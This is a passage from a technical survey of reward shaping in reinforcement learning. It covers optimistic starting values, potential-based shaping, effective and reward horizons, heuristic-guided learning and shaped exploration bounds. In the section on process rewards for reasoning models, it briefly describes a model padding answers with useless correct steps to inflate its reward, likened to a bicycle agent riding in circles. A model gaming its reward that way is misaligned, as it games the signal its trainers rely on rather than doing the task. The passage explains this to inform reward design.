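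Too much optimism prolongs exploration. On a 20-by-20 maze in which moves often went astray, Matignon and colleagues' optimistic agents found the goal sooner in the first trials, but later took more steps per trial because they were still exploring. This lasted longer the further the starting value lay above the line, because an update that compares two untouched entries closes only a fraction α(1−γ) of the gap, which is 1% at their settings of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

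Koenig's bound does not account for randomness. When outcomes are random, an unlucky result can push a good action's estimated value below that of a worse action, and a greedy learner may then never try the good action again. Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with optimistic starting values and a small enough constant learning rate, the estimates after any given update are very likely to be no more than a small margin below the true values. This guards against abandoning good actions, but it does not limit the learning time.

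In their experiments, optimistic starting values did better in one task and worse in another. In the first task, an easy chain of states led to a reward of 1 and a harder chain to a reward of 10. Learners with pessimistic tables soon settled on the smaller reward. Although they took a random action a tenth of the time, they needed longer to learn the better route than a learner that always acted at random. A learner with an optimistic table was faster than the pessimistic ones by a factor that grew exponentially with the number of states. The second task had only one goal, so learners could not settle on a worse one. In that task, a table with pessimistic but non-zero entries did better than the optimistic one, which needed many updates to bring its values down.

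### The best possible guess, and the 1999 experiments

The natural candidate for a potential is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, work out what the shaped rewards then look like. The average shaped reward for action a in state s is

E[ r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) ] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. In cell 18 of the corridor, where V* is 0.95, the correct lever earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.95 = 0 and the trapdoor lever earns −0.95. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run. A task of twenty steps becomes twenty separate choices between two levers. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, makes the matching point about planning with known transition probabilities: starting from zeros, the repeated Bellman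 update finishes in one round.

The agent still has to try the levers, because starting values taken from V* reflect how good each cell is but are the same for every lever in that cell. Where outcomes are random, the shaped reward of a good action is zero only on average, so one bad result does not show that the action was wrong.

A designer who knew V* would have little left to learn, so the practical question is how well a rough estimate works. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this in 1999 on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Klassen gives the set-up. Each step costs 1, there is no discounting, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore gains about 0.8 of a cell on average, which suggests the potential

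Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8

where the Manhattan distance counts horizontal plus vertical moves. From corner to corner of a 10-by-10 grid it is 18, so Φ₀ is −22.5 at the start. The learning curves compare agents trained with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping. Ng and colleagues concluded that potentials based on distances and subgoals can lead to "substantial reductions in learning time".

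Half of Φ₀ is a poor estimate of V*, but it is optimistic and ranks the cells correctly. If the table starts at zero, the potential gives the first corner a starting value of −11.25, while its true value is about −22.5. The unshaped agent is also optimistic, since zero is higher than the value of any state in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. The comparison therefore measures how much correctly ranked starting values help an agent that would have explored systematically anyway.

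In a second experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The designers needed only a guess t at the length of the whole trip. With n of the five subgoals done, they set

Φ₀(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where the 0.5 places the agent halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, so the agent earns a shaping reward of 8 for a flag and nothing for the steps in between. The experiment also included a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

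### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding 10 to the potential of every non-terminal state changes neither the best policy nor the order in which the potential ranks those states. At γ = 0.99 it does change the reward for every ordinary step:

γ(Φ(s′) + 10) − (Φ(s) + 10) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − 0.1

The potential at the end of an attempt must stay at zero, so shaping lowers the reward for the last step by the full 10. Over a whole attempt, shaping lowers the discounted total reward by 10, however long the attempt lasts. By Wiewiora's theorem, this shaping is equivalent to raising every starting value in the table by 10, which can turn a pessimistic learner into an optimistic one.

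Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to work out which constant suits a given learner. If all entries start at Q₀, a first update raises an entry only when the shaped reward is greater than (1−γ)Q₀. Steps to a higher potential should pass this test and other steps should fail it. When an ordinary step has a task reward of r, the way to get there is to change the reward for each step by

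b = (1−γ)Q₀ − r

which means adding −b/(1−γ) to the potential. Multiplying the potential by a larger number is no substitute. The step into the goal has to remain attractive and every other ending unattractive, and in a task that pays 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, this confines the potential to a range of width 1.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the action values start at the wrong constant. With Φ = V* on a 25-by-25 grid, learning did not converge within 100,000 steps when all values started at −1 or at 1. Starting at zero worked well but took a while to settle, because untried actions had the same value as the best ones. Starting slightly below zero solved this problem, because the best action's value rose above those of untried actions as soon as the agent found it.

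Müller and Kudenko then ran Q-learning on grids with a potential based on the Manhattan distance, for starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal carried a reward, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps if b matched the formula, and otherwise made no progress. When each step cost 1, again only the matching b worked, and only in some of the five runs. With γ = 0.95 and a table of zeros, b is 1. This lowers every potential by 20 and so adds 20 to the reward for the last step of any attempt. Attempts also ended after 250 steps, and some agents learned to return to places where they had once run out of time.

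When potentials vary continuously, the shaping reward can also have the wrong sign for small changes. At γ = 0.99, a step up from potential 50 to 50.5 earns 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, although it is an improvement. With negative potentials, a step down can earn a positive reward, as when a step from −50 to −50.5 earns +0.005. In general, the sign is wrong when such a change is smaller than (1−γ)/γ times the size of the current potential. Adding a constant to the potential can move the point at which this error vanishes, but it cannot remove the error everywhere.

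Müller and Kudenko fix this by using an exponential, 32 to the power Φ. If b is also set correctly, the smallest improvement that earns a positive signal is the same everywhere. At γ = 0.95, this minimum is about 0.015 on a scale where Φ runs from 0 to 1. One step on a 25-by-25 grid changes the scaled distance by 1/48, or about 0.021, which is slightly above the minimum.

They also tried constants with DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential was highest when the pole was vertical. The agent learned faster and reached a better policy with every b of zero or less than it did without shaping, but it could hardly balance the pole with every positive b. This may be because, at γ = 0.99, a b of 1 adds 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls.

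In Mountain Car, an underpowered car receives a reward of −1 per step until it has rocked its way out of a valley. The potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the penalty for each step, did better. Speed was an imperfect potential because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction.

### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence holds only if the potential is fixed. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that no change to the table of starting values can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes during training.

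Wiewiora's algebra still holds for a neural network if the unshaped learner adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term, because the errors are the same and the fixed term has no parameters to adjust. It may not hold if the network's initial weights are instead set so that its outputs resemble Φ. Every update to a network can also change the values of states the agent has never seen, whereas a table entry keeps its starting value until the agent tries that action.

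Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* with ten small networks whose outputs start near 3. After training on a few points, the networks gave widely different values elsewhere, and the optimism was no longer dependable. They therefore keep the optimism outside the network, in a separate term that shrinks as the agent repeats an action.

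In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) subtract a constant from every reward, which amounts to starting with optimistic values. They report better exploration with networks as well as tables. Their argument for networks relies on diagrams and experiments, and the diagrams assume that values for unvisited states stay high while the network learns about other states. Rashid and colleagues' example undermines that assumption.

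The DQN results of Müller and Kudenko are consistent with the theory on the sign and rough size of b, but only in two small tasks. Müller and Kudenko did not try to match b to the network's initial outputs, because those outputs can drift before the agent reaches the states concerned. Koenig's n³ bound assumes a separate entry for every state-action pair, so it does not carry over to a network that shares parameters among them. Wiewiora left the analysis of agents with a restricted state representation to future work, but suspected that shaping might still help them, since a designer can choose any potential function, even one the agent could not represent.

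## How shaping can shorten the horizon of a task

When V* is the potential, a learner can find the best action from immediate rewards alone, but this saves time only if the learner stops looking further ahead. With a less accurate potential, it may still need to look several steps ahead, and theorists have measured that distance in three ways. The *reward horizon* is the number of steps after which the rewards collected so far identify the best first action. Heuristic-guided learning uses the horizon 1/(1−γ), which it shortens by lowering the discount factor γ, and it adds an estimate of future reward to make up for the heavier discounting. The *effective horizon* measures how much search a learner needs if it estimates the value of everything beyond the next few steps by acting at random.

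### The reward horizon

The 1999 theorem on policy invariance did not explain which shaping rewards speed up learning. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain this for attempts of at most L actions from a fixed starting state. They call the set of states that the optimal policy can reach the critical region. A policy only has to act well in these states, and there may be few of them. Without randomness, the optimal policy enters at most one new state per action, however many states the task has.

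A task can be shortened by starting it in a state s of the critical region and stopping it after H actions. The full task has a reward horizon of H if, for every such s, the best policy for the shortened task begins with the action that is best in the full task. Laud and DeJong also require that the returns not be too noisy to compare. The trapdoor corridor has a reward horizon of 20, because from cell 0 the agent cannot earn anything in fewer steps. A bonus of 0.1 for each new cell reduces the horizon to 1, and a bonus of 0.5 for every fifth cell reduces it to 5.

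Their algorithm takes H as an input and learns the critical region by working forwards from the start. When it reaches a state for which it has not yet chosen an action, it tries one of the possible H-step policies from there and records the reward. Once it has tried each policy often enough, it takes the first action of the one with the highest average reward, and always takes that action in that state afterwards. Later attempts therefore reach the states beyond more often. The algorithm stops after enough consecutive attempts pass only through states for which it has already chosen an action.

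With |A| actions and no randomness, there are |A|ᴴ sequences to try in each state, which is why the computation needed grows exponentially with H. The corridor with a bonus every fifth cell has at most 32 sequences in each of 20 cells, or 640 in total, compared with about a million when only the goal carries a reward. If an action can lead to k different states, Laud and DeJong put the number of policies at kᴴ⁻¹|A|ᴴ. This is too low once H reaches 3, because a policy must specify an action for every state the agent might reach, so the true number grows even faster with H. With two actions, two outcomes for each and H = 3, their formula gives 32 policies, but there can be 128.

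The number of attempts the algorithm needs does not depend on the total number of states. The algorithm compares the average returns of policies and stores nothing about states off its path, and once it has settled on an action, it explores only where that action leads. The number of attempts grows slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region, and it also grows with 1/p, where p is the probability of reaching the region's least accessible state.

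Laud (2004) points out in his thesis, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that the exponential growth with the horizon H comes partly from treating every policy separately. On an open grid with four moves, an agent can reach at most 2H² + 2H + 1 cells within H steps. For H = 5, that is 61 cells, compared with 1,024 possible sequences of moves. An algorithm that pooled what it learned about each cell could avoid the exponential growth.

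Laud and DeJong also ran an experiment with ordinary Q-learning, which does not explicitly use H. A simulated two-legged walker had to travel as far as possible in about 30 actions. They delivered the reward from a previously successful shaping function after every action, every fifth action or every fifteenth action. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 attempts with shaping at every action, 2,700 at every fifth, 4,500 at every fifteenth and 7,000 with no shaping.

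The theory predicts this order, though the growth is far from exponential. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of delay. At the end of each interval, the agent received the average of the shaping rewards rather than their sum, so longer intervals also meant much less total shaping reward.

Besides a short reward horizon, Laud requires that the action that looks best over H steps of the shaped task be nearly best in the original task. Otherwise, he notes, a designer could attach a huge reward to a randomly chosen action, which would reduce the horizon to 1 but teach the wrong policy. Potential-based shaping can meet this requirement because, after H steps, the telescoping sum leaves the discounted potential of the last state, which stands in for everything the agent would earn after it. With V* as the potential, one step is enough. Laud also considers a potential that equals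 the true value in a few subgoal states and the lowest value of any state everywhere else. This gives a horizon of n steps if an agent following the optimal policy from anywhere in the critical region is very likely to be in a subgoal state n steps later.

### Replacing the distant future with a heuristic

A learner that keeps its original discount factor still tries to work out the distant future for itself, even when the potential already describes it. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the discount as well as the reward. They start from a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at V*(s), and a number λ between 0 and 1. Where the Bellman equation uses the value of the next state, they use a mixture with weight 1−λ on the heuristic and λ on the learner's own estimate. The agent then solves a task with reward

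r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1−λ)γ · E[ h(s′) ]

and discount factor λγ. With λ = 1 this is the original task, and with λ = 0 it is a series of one-step choices. The same method can be described as potential-based shaping with Φ = h at the original γ, followed by learning at the lower discount λγ. The resulting reward differs from r̃ by λγh(s′) − h(s), which is itself potential-based for the lower discount.

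If γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the new discount factor is 0.891, and the horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, which ends the episode, or wait 50 steps for a reward of 10. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.05. At 0.891, it is worth about 0.03, so an agent that only lowered its discount factor would take the immediate reward. If h equals V*, adding 0.099 · h(s′) at each step restores the value of waiting to 6.05. If h is only half of V*, waiting is worth about 3.0, and the agent still correctly waits.

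To see what a wrong heuristic costs in general, Cheng and colleagues split the loss of a policy π, measured on the original task, into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Regret + Bias

Regret = λ[ Ṽ*(s₀) − Ṽ^π(s₀) ] + (1−λ)/(1−γ) · E[ Ṽ*(s) − Ṽ^π(s) ]

Bias = V*(s₀) − Ṽ*(s₀) + γ(1−λ)/(1−γ) · E[ h(s′) − Ṽ*(s′) ]

A tilde marks values in the reshaped task, and E averages over the states that π passes through in the original task. The regret is zero if π solves the reshaped task perfectly. Its second term has a weight of 10 in the example, so the learner must do well in every state it goes on to visit and not just at the start. The bias comes from solving a different task. Lowering λ shortens the horizon, which makes the regret easier to reduce with a limited number of samples, but it also gives the heuristic's errors more weight. If h is within ε of V* in every state, the formula limits the bias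 to 2γ(1−λ)ε/(1−γ), about 20ε in the example. (Cheng and colleagues state a looser limit of about 119ε.)

Overestimates and underestimates do different kinds of damage. An underestimate matters only in states that the optimal policy visits, where it makes the right path look worse. An overestimate matters wherever the agent goes, because it can draw the agent into a state that has nothing to offer and keep it there. Cheng and colleagues show that a heuristic does no harm of the second kind if, in every state,

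h(s) ≤ max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ · E[ h(s′) ] )

Such a heuristic is called improvable. The value function of any policy is improvable, and so is h = 0 when no reward is negative. Offline methods, which learn from stored data, can also produce an improvable heuristic if they are pessimistic, meaning they give low values to actions the data do not cover. The data then need to cover only the states on the optimal path.

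This is compatible with the advantage of optimistic starting values in Q-learning, because a starting value disappears once the agent has tried the action often enough, whereas an overestimate in h remains part of the reward while λ is below 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ towards 1 during training.

They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks with 30 runs each, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. In a reaching task with sparse rewards, the heuristic was based on the distance to the target, and the guided agent learned much faster than plain SAC. In the other four tasks, they fitted the heuristic to returns in stored data. Learning was again faster, though the gain was small in one task and the agent may have settled on a worse policy in another. The same schedule of λ with h = 0 brought no improvement, so the faster learning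 came from the heuristic.

Using h as a potential without lowering the discount did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the long horizon that remained and partly to the change in the size of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tuned the schedule of λ for each task and heuristic but describe no similar adjustment to the potential. Müller and Kudenko showed that adding a constant to the potential can determine whether an agent learns at all.

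### A smaller discount as a regulariser

With h = 0, the reward stays the same and only the discount factor is lower. This can help even though the agent then ignores rewards that count in the final evaluation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the benefit as protection against overfitting. The agent in the paper estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state, then plans as if the estimates were correct. A long horizon lets it make complex plans that rely on chance patterns in the data.

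For a given reward function, the discount factor γ limits which policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state qualifies. The set of such policies never shrinks as γ grows, and near γ = 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A lower discount factor therefore leaves the planner fewer policies to choose from, just as a simpler statistical model has fewer ways to fit noise.

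For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1−δ, planning with γ when the true discount is γ_eval loses at most

(γ_eval − γ) / [ (1−γ_eval)(1−γ) ] + 2/(1−γ)² · √[ log(2|S||A|N/δ) / (2n) ]

where N is the number of policies in the set. The first term is the cost of caring too little about the future, and the second is the cost of the estimation errors. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.891 divides the factor 1/(1−γ)² by about 119. But the first term rises from 0 to 91, when no policy can be worth more than 100. The bound explains why there is a trade-off but is much too loose for choosing a discount.

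Jiang and colleagues tested this trade-off on 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and a true discount of 0.99. The loss was U-shaped in γ, and the best γ rose as the agent received more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same U-shape for lower discounts, more random exploration and simpler policies.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalence for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy by the same kind of update as Q-learning. Using γ in place of γ_eval has the same effect as keeping γ_eval, multiplying the rewards by γ_eval/γ, and adding a penalty

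(γ_eval − γ)/(2γ) · V(s)²

for each state in the data, with a suitably adjusted learning rate. At 0.891 and 0.99 the coefficient is about 0.056. The penalty pulls every estimate towards zero. In heuristic-guided learning, h takes the place of zero, which is why a good heuristic makes a short horizon less costly.

The penalty applies each time a state occurs in the data, so it has the least effect on rarely visited states, whose estimates are the least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower discount to help most when the data cover the states evenly, and their tests on small random grids confirmed this. A lower discount also helped more when there was little data and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the state space. In these tests, an ordinary penalty on the squared values worked about as well as a lower discount.

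### The effective horizon

The value function of a random policy can make a good heuristic. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues found that it led to the optimal policy with half the original discount factor. The random policy itself performed badly, but its value function ranked the states usefully.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed the Q-function of a policy that chooses every action with equal probability in each of 155 deterministic benchmark tasks. In 104 of the tasks, always taking the action with the highest Q-value under this random policy is optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51.

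They built an algorithm on this observation, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). To choose the first action, GORP tries each one, completes the attempt at random m times, and averages the total rewards. It fixes the action with the highest average and moves on to the second step. If random completions give a misleading ranking, it can try every sequence of k actions before the random part begins, and then keep the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and attempts of T steps, the total number of steps is

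T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It replaces T in the exponent of the worst-case bound.

A test with 20 two-choice questions shows how the effective horizon differs from the reward horizon. The agent learns its score only at the end, so the reward horizon is 20. But a correct first answer raises the average score by a full point even if the agent guesses the rest. With 30 random completions per answer, GORP has a better than even chance of getting all 20 questions right, so the effective horizon is below 6 (1 + log₂ 30 ≈ 5.9). GORP makes 1,200 attempts, compared with about a million possible sets of answers. If the agent instead scored a point only for answering every question correctly, random completions would almost never succeed and the effective horizon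 would be about 20.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 180 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Across the tasks that PPO solved, the bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best of the four older bounds and 0.24 for the worst-case bound. The bound was typically off by a factor of 31. With the best cut-off for these data, it also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed within five million steps in 86% of the tasks, while always predicting success would have been right in 61%. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74, close to the correlation of 0.77 between the DQN and PPO results.

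*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to random outcomes. GORP depends on returning to exactly the same state, which is often impossible when outcomes are random. The paper's algorithm, SQIRL, instead fits a neural network to the returns of random attempts and then applies at most a few Bellman updates. The measure becomes k + log_A(1/Δ²), where k−1 is the number of updates and Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action after those updates.

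Each action in the 155 tasks had a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one, which made the tasks random. Acting greedily on the random policy's values could still nearly solve more than half of them. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, PPO 96 and DQN 76, and every task SQIRL solved was also solved by PPO or DQN. Across the tasks that both SQIRL and PPO solved, the numbers of steps they needed had a rank correlation of 0.83. SQIRL had the advantage of separate settings of k and m for each task, and these results compare algorithms rather than testing the bound itself.

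### What shaping does to the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues also made 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid tasks and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual one. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older bound, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed planning window, did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70).

They conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effects of shaping, but their figures on the size of the change do not support this. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Three of the older bounds do not depend on the reward and so always predict no change, yet they were typically off by factors of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. These small errors also mean that shaping usually made little difference to learning time in these tasks.

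Potential-based shaping does not change the effective horizon if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends. It subtracts the same Φ(s) from the return of every random completion that starts in s, so the differences between GORP's averages stay the same. Any predicted change must come from shaping rewards that do not fully meet these conditions, such as those with a non-zero potential at a time limit, or from the approximations used to calculate the bound.

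The two measures differ in the corridor if the designer uses the potential Φ = 0.1 × the cell number, with no discounting and a potential of zero at the trapdoors and the goal. The correct lever still looks better after one step. But an agent that falls through a trapdoor loses all the shaping reward it gained on the way, so GORP gets the same total reward from a failed attempt wherever it ended.

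| Task | Reward horizon | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, reward only at the goal | 20 | about 20 |
| Corridor, 0.1 for each new cell, kept after a fall | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor, potential of 0.1 per cell, zero at the end | 1 | about 20 |
| Twenty questions, score given at the end | 20 | below 6 |

Exact potential-based shaping therefore helps a learner that does not look ahead to the end of an attempt, or one that updates its estimates from the estimated value of the next state, as Q-learning does. It does not help a learner that compares only the total rewards of complete attempts.

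### Rewarding the steps of a chain of reasoning

Rewards can similarly come early or late when language models are trained to solve mathematical problems. An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if not. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a checker exists but do not show which step went wrong, while process rewards are harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. It cites *Let's Verify Step by Step* as evidence that labels for individual steps can improve reasoning.

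Process rewards can shorten the reward horizon to a single step, but the twenty-question test shows that late rewards do not always make a task hard. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if one dataset can cover reasonably well whatever any policy would do, learning from outcomes instead of process rewards multiplies the number of samples needed by at most about the number of steps. The paper also gives a family of problems, of dimension d, in which a learner with process rewards gets within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² attempts, while one with outcome rewards needs exponentially many.

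The twenty questions also show where the factor for the number of steps comes from. Suppose the agent is told only whether it passed, and its probability of passing is its score divided by 20. A correct first answer then raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and GORP needs about 20 times as many completions to detect this as it does when given the score. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) bases a lower bound on a task of this kind, in which one of two actions is better at each step and the whole attempt gets a single noisy label.

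In practice, models have learned to reason well from outcomes alone, and designers have derived useful process rewards automatically from outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) takes these results as a sign that the statistical advantage of step-by-step supervision may be less fundamental than people had thought.

If a process reward gives every correct step a positive score, a model can raise its total by adding correct but useless steps, much as the bicycle agent earned reward by riding in circles. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process rewards can make training less stable and lead to needlessly long reasoning unless the designer adds a constraint on the whole answer. *SHAPE* (2026) notes that learned process rewards require a separately trained reward model and are prone to exploitation.

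*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. A second model μ, the prover, supplies that chance. If V^μ(s) is the probability that the prover would reach the right answer from the partial solution s, a step from s to s′ earns

V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)

so a useless step earns nothing. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = V^μ and γ = 1, since writing a step leads to only one next state. If training credited each step with all the progress that followed it, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus V^μ(s), and the process reward would add no information. The method instead credits each step with its own progress only, together with the usual outcome-based value. The process part thus works like heuristic-guided learning with λ = 0 and the prover's value function as h.

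The prover should not be the model in training, because the progress reward would then repeat what the outcome-based value already contains. In a small artificial task, training on the combined progress and outcome rewards took a tenth of the samples that outcome rewards alone required. With a suitable prover, a mediocre initial model reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations. Because only immediate progress counts, the guarantee of policy invariance does not apply, and a prover that inaccurately rates how useful steps are can mislead the model.

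### Using the measures before training

A designer would like to compare several shaping rewards before training on any of them. The reward horizon is hard to use for this because its definition refers to the states and actions of the optimal policy. Laud suggests running his algorithm with H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the designer then needs another way to tell when the resulting policy is good enough.

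In heuristic-guided learning, the designer sets the shorter horizon, so it is known in advance. If the transition probabilities are also known, the designer can check whether h is improvable by looking one step ahead in each state. The size of the bias still depends on V*. When h = 0, the task itself may provide some information about the bias. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies properties that limit the loss from a short horizon when the transition probabilities are known, and some of these depend only on the reward function.

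Calculating the effective horizon generally requires a complete table of the task's states and transitions, which is enough to solve the task directly. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) estimates the horizon from random samples, but only for small, deterministic tasks. Running GORP on a larger task would also give an estimate, but that is already a form of training.

The measures are more useful as advice on choosing a potential. Laud's analysis and that of Cheng and colleagues both support a potential that resembles V* along the route a good policy would take. Away from that route, underestimating V* is safer than overestimating it, according to the analysis of pessimistic heuristics. A designer who knows roughly what good behaviour looks like can often follow this advice without calculating anything.

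A reward can shorten the effective horizon if a good early action leads to a higher return even when the agent plays the rest of the attempt at random. A designer could test each candidate reward in a few states where the right action is known, by running some random attempts after each action and checking whether the right one gives a higher return than the others. This test could compare rewards such as the corridor's bonus for each new cell. It could not rank potential-based rewards whose potential is zero at the end of an attempt, because they leave the differences in expected return between actions unchanged.

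## How shaping can reduce the states that must be explored

An agent that needs to look only a few steps ahead may still have a huge number of states to search. Shaping can also shrink this number by identifying whole regions that are not worth entering. Gupta and colleagues worked out how much this can reduce exploration for an agent that already explores systematically.

### Exploring by optimism

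They started from UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). UCBVI gives every action the highest value that is still plausible given the data. This is like using optimistic starting values, except that UCBVI keeps recalculating the optimism from the data.

Before each attempt, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from all the data so far. It then adds a bonus of order H/√N to the reward for each action, where H is the number of steps per attempt and N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. It solves the resulting task as if the estimates were exact and follows the solution. With rewards between 0 and 1, the next state is worth between 0 and H, so an average over N observations is typically off by an amount of order H/√N. A bonus of this size compensates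 for estimates that are too low by chance. With H = 20, and leaving out constants, the bonus is 2 after 100 tries and 0.2 after 10,000.

Untried actions have the largest bonus, so the agent heads for them wherever they are. Without knowledge of the task, it must visit every state.

Chi and colleagues bound UCBVI's regret over K attempts by about √(SAH³K) + H³S²A, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. No algorithm can improve on the first term in the worst case. UCBVI needs a refined bonus to reach it, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) says saves a factor of √H. The second term is larger until K reaches about S³AH³, or about 170 million attempts in the corridor with trapdoors. A later algorithm, MVP, achieves the first term without this delay.

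### Adding a hint

Gupta and colleagues' version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives a hint Ṽ, which is a rough guess at V*, and a factor β of at least 1 such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state s

The algorithm uses this upper limit to scale the bonus, which becomes roughly βṼ/√N instead of H/√N. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). The estimates stay optimistic because the true value never exceeds the cap and the smaller bonus still covers the likely error.

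The bonus can be reduced without knowing where the goal is. If the only reward is a single 1 at the goal, the constant hint Ṽ = 1 reduces the bonus by a factor of H. But to reduce the number of states the agent must visit, the hint has to assign different values to good and bad states.

According to the hint, action a in state s can be worth at most

Qᵘ(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[ Ṽ(s′) ]

The hint rules out action a in state s by a margin Δ if Qᵘ(s, a) + Δ ≤ V*(s). It rules out a state if every path from the start to that state includes a ruled-out action. The remaining states form the *effective state space*.

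The agent does not know V*, so it cannot list these states in advance. But its estimate for the best action stays at or above V*(s), while its estimate for a ruled-out action falls towards Qᵘ(s, a) as the bonus shrinks. Once the bonus and the remaining error together are smaller than Δ, the best action has the higher estimate and the agent never takes the ruled-out action again. The number of tries this takes is proportional to (β · max Ṽ/Δ)², times a logarithm.

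### A maze with a useless half

Suppose a corridor has 40 cells and no trapdoors, and the agent can step left or right. It starts in cell 21 and earns 1 for reaching cell 40. With γ = 0.95, the start is worth 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.397, and stepping left first is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.358. Suppose also that βṼ is 5% above V* everywhere. Since γ multiplies the hint term in Qᵘ, Qᵘ for the step left is about 0.376. This is 0.021 below the value of the start, so the hint rules out that step and, with it, all 20 cells on the left.

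Gupta and colleagues' regret bound has the leading term

H · β · max Ṽ · √(S_rem · A · K)

where S_rem is the number of remaining states. The other terms grow only logarithmically with K. If everything else stays the same, halving the number of states multiplies the leading term by √½, a cut of about 29%. The average regret per attempt shrinks as √(S_rem/K), so the agent needs half as many attempts to reach the same average. A hint that left 1% of the states would cut the leading term by 90%.

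The proof of the bound separates attempts that enter the ruled-out region from those that do not. The agent can enter only by taking a ruled-out action at the edge of the region, and it takes each of these a limited number of times. The number of attempts that enter therefore grows only logarithmically, however many states lie beyond the edge. In all other attempts, the agent stays among the remaining states, where the bonuses limit its regret. The bonuses for one action are proportional to 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, which add up to at most 2√N after N tries. The total is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over all S_rem · A state-action pairs, which gives the square root in the bound.

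A hint can rule out more states when a step in the wrong direction loses more value. In this corridor, a wrong step loses just under 10% of the value, so a hint that overestimates every cell's value by more than about 11% rules out nothing. Gupta and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a similar chain at γ = 0.8, where a wrong step loses 36% and a rough hint eliminates about half the states.

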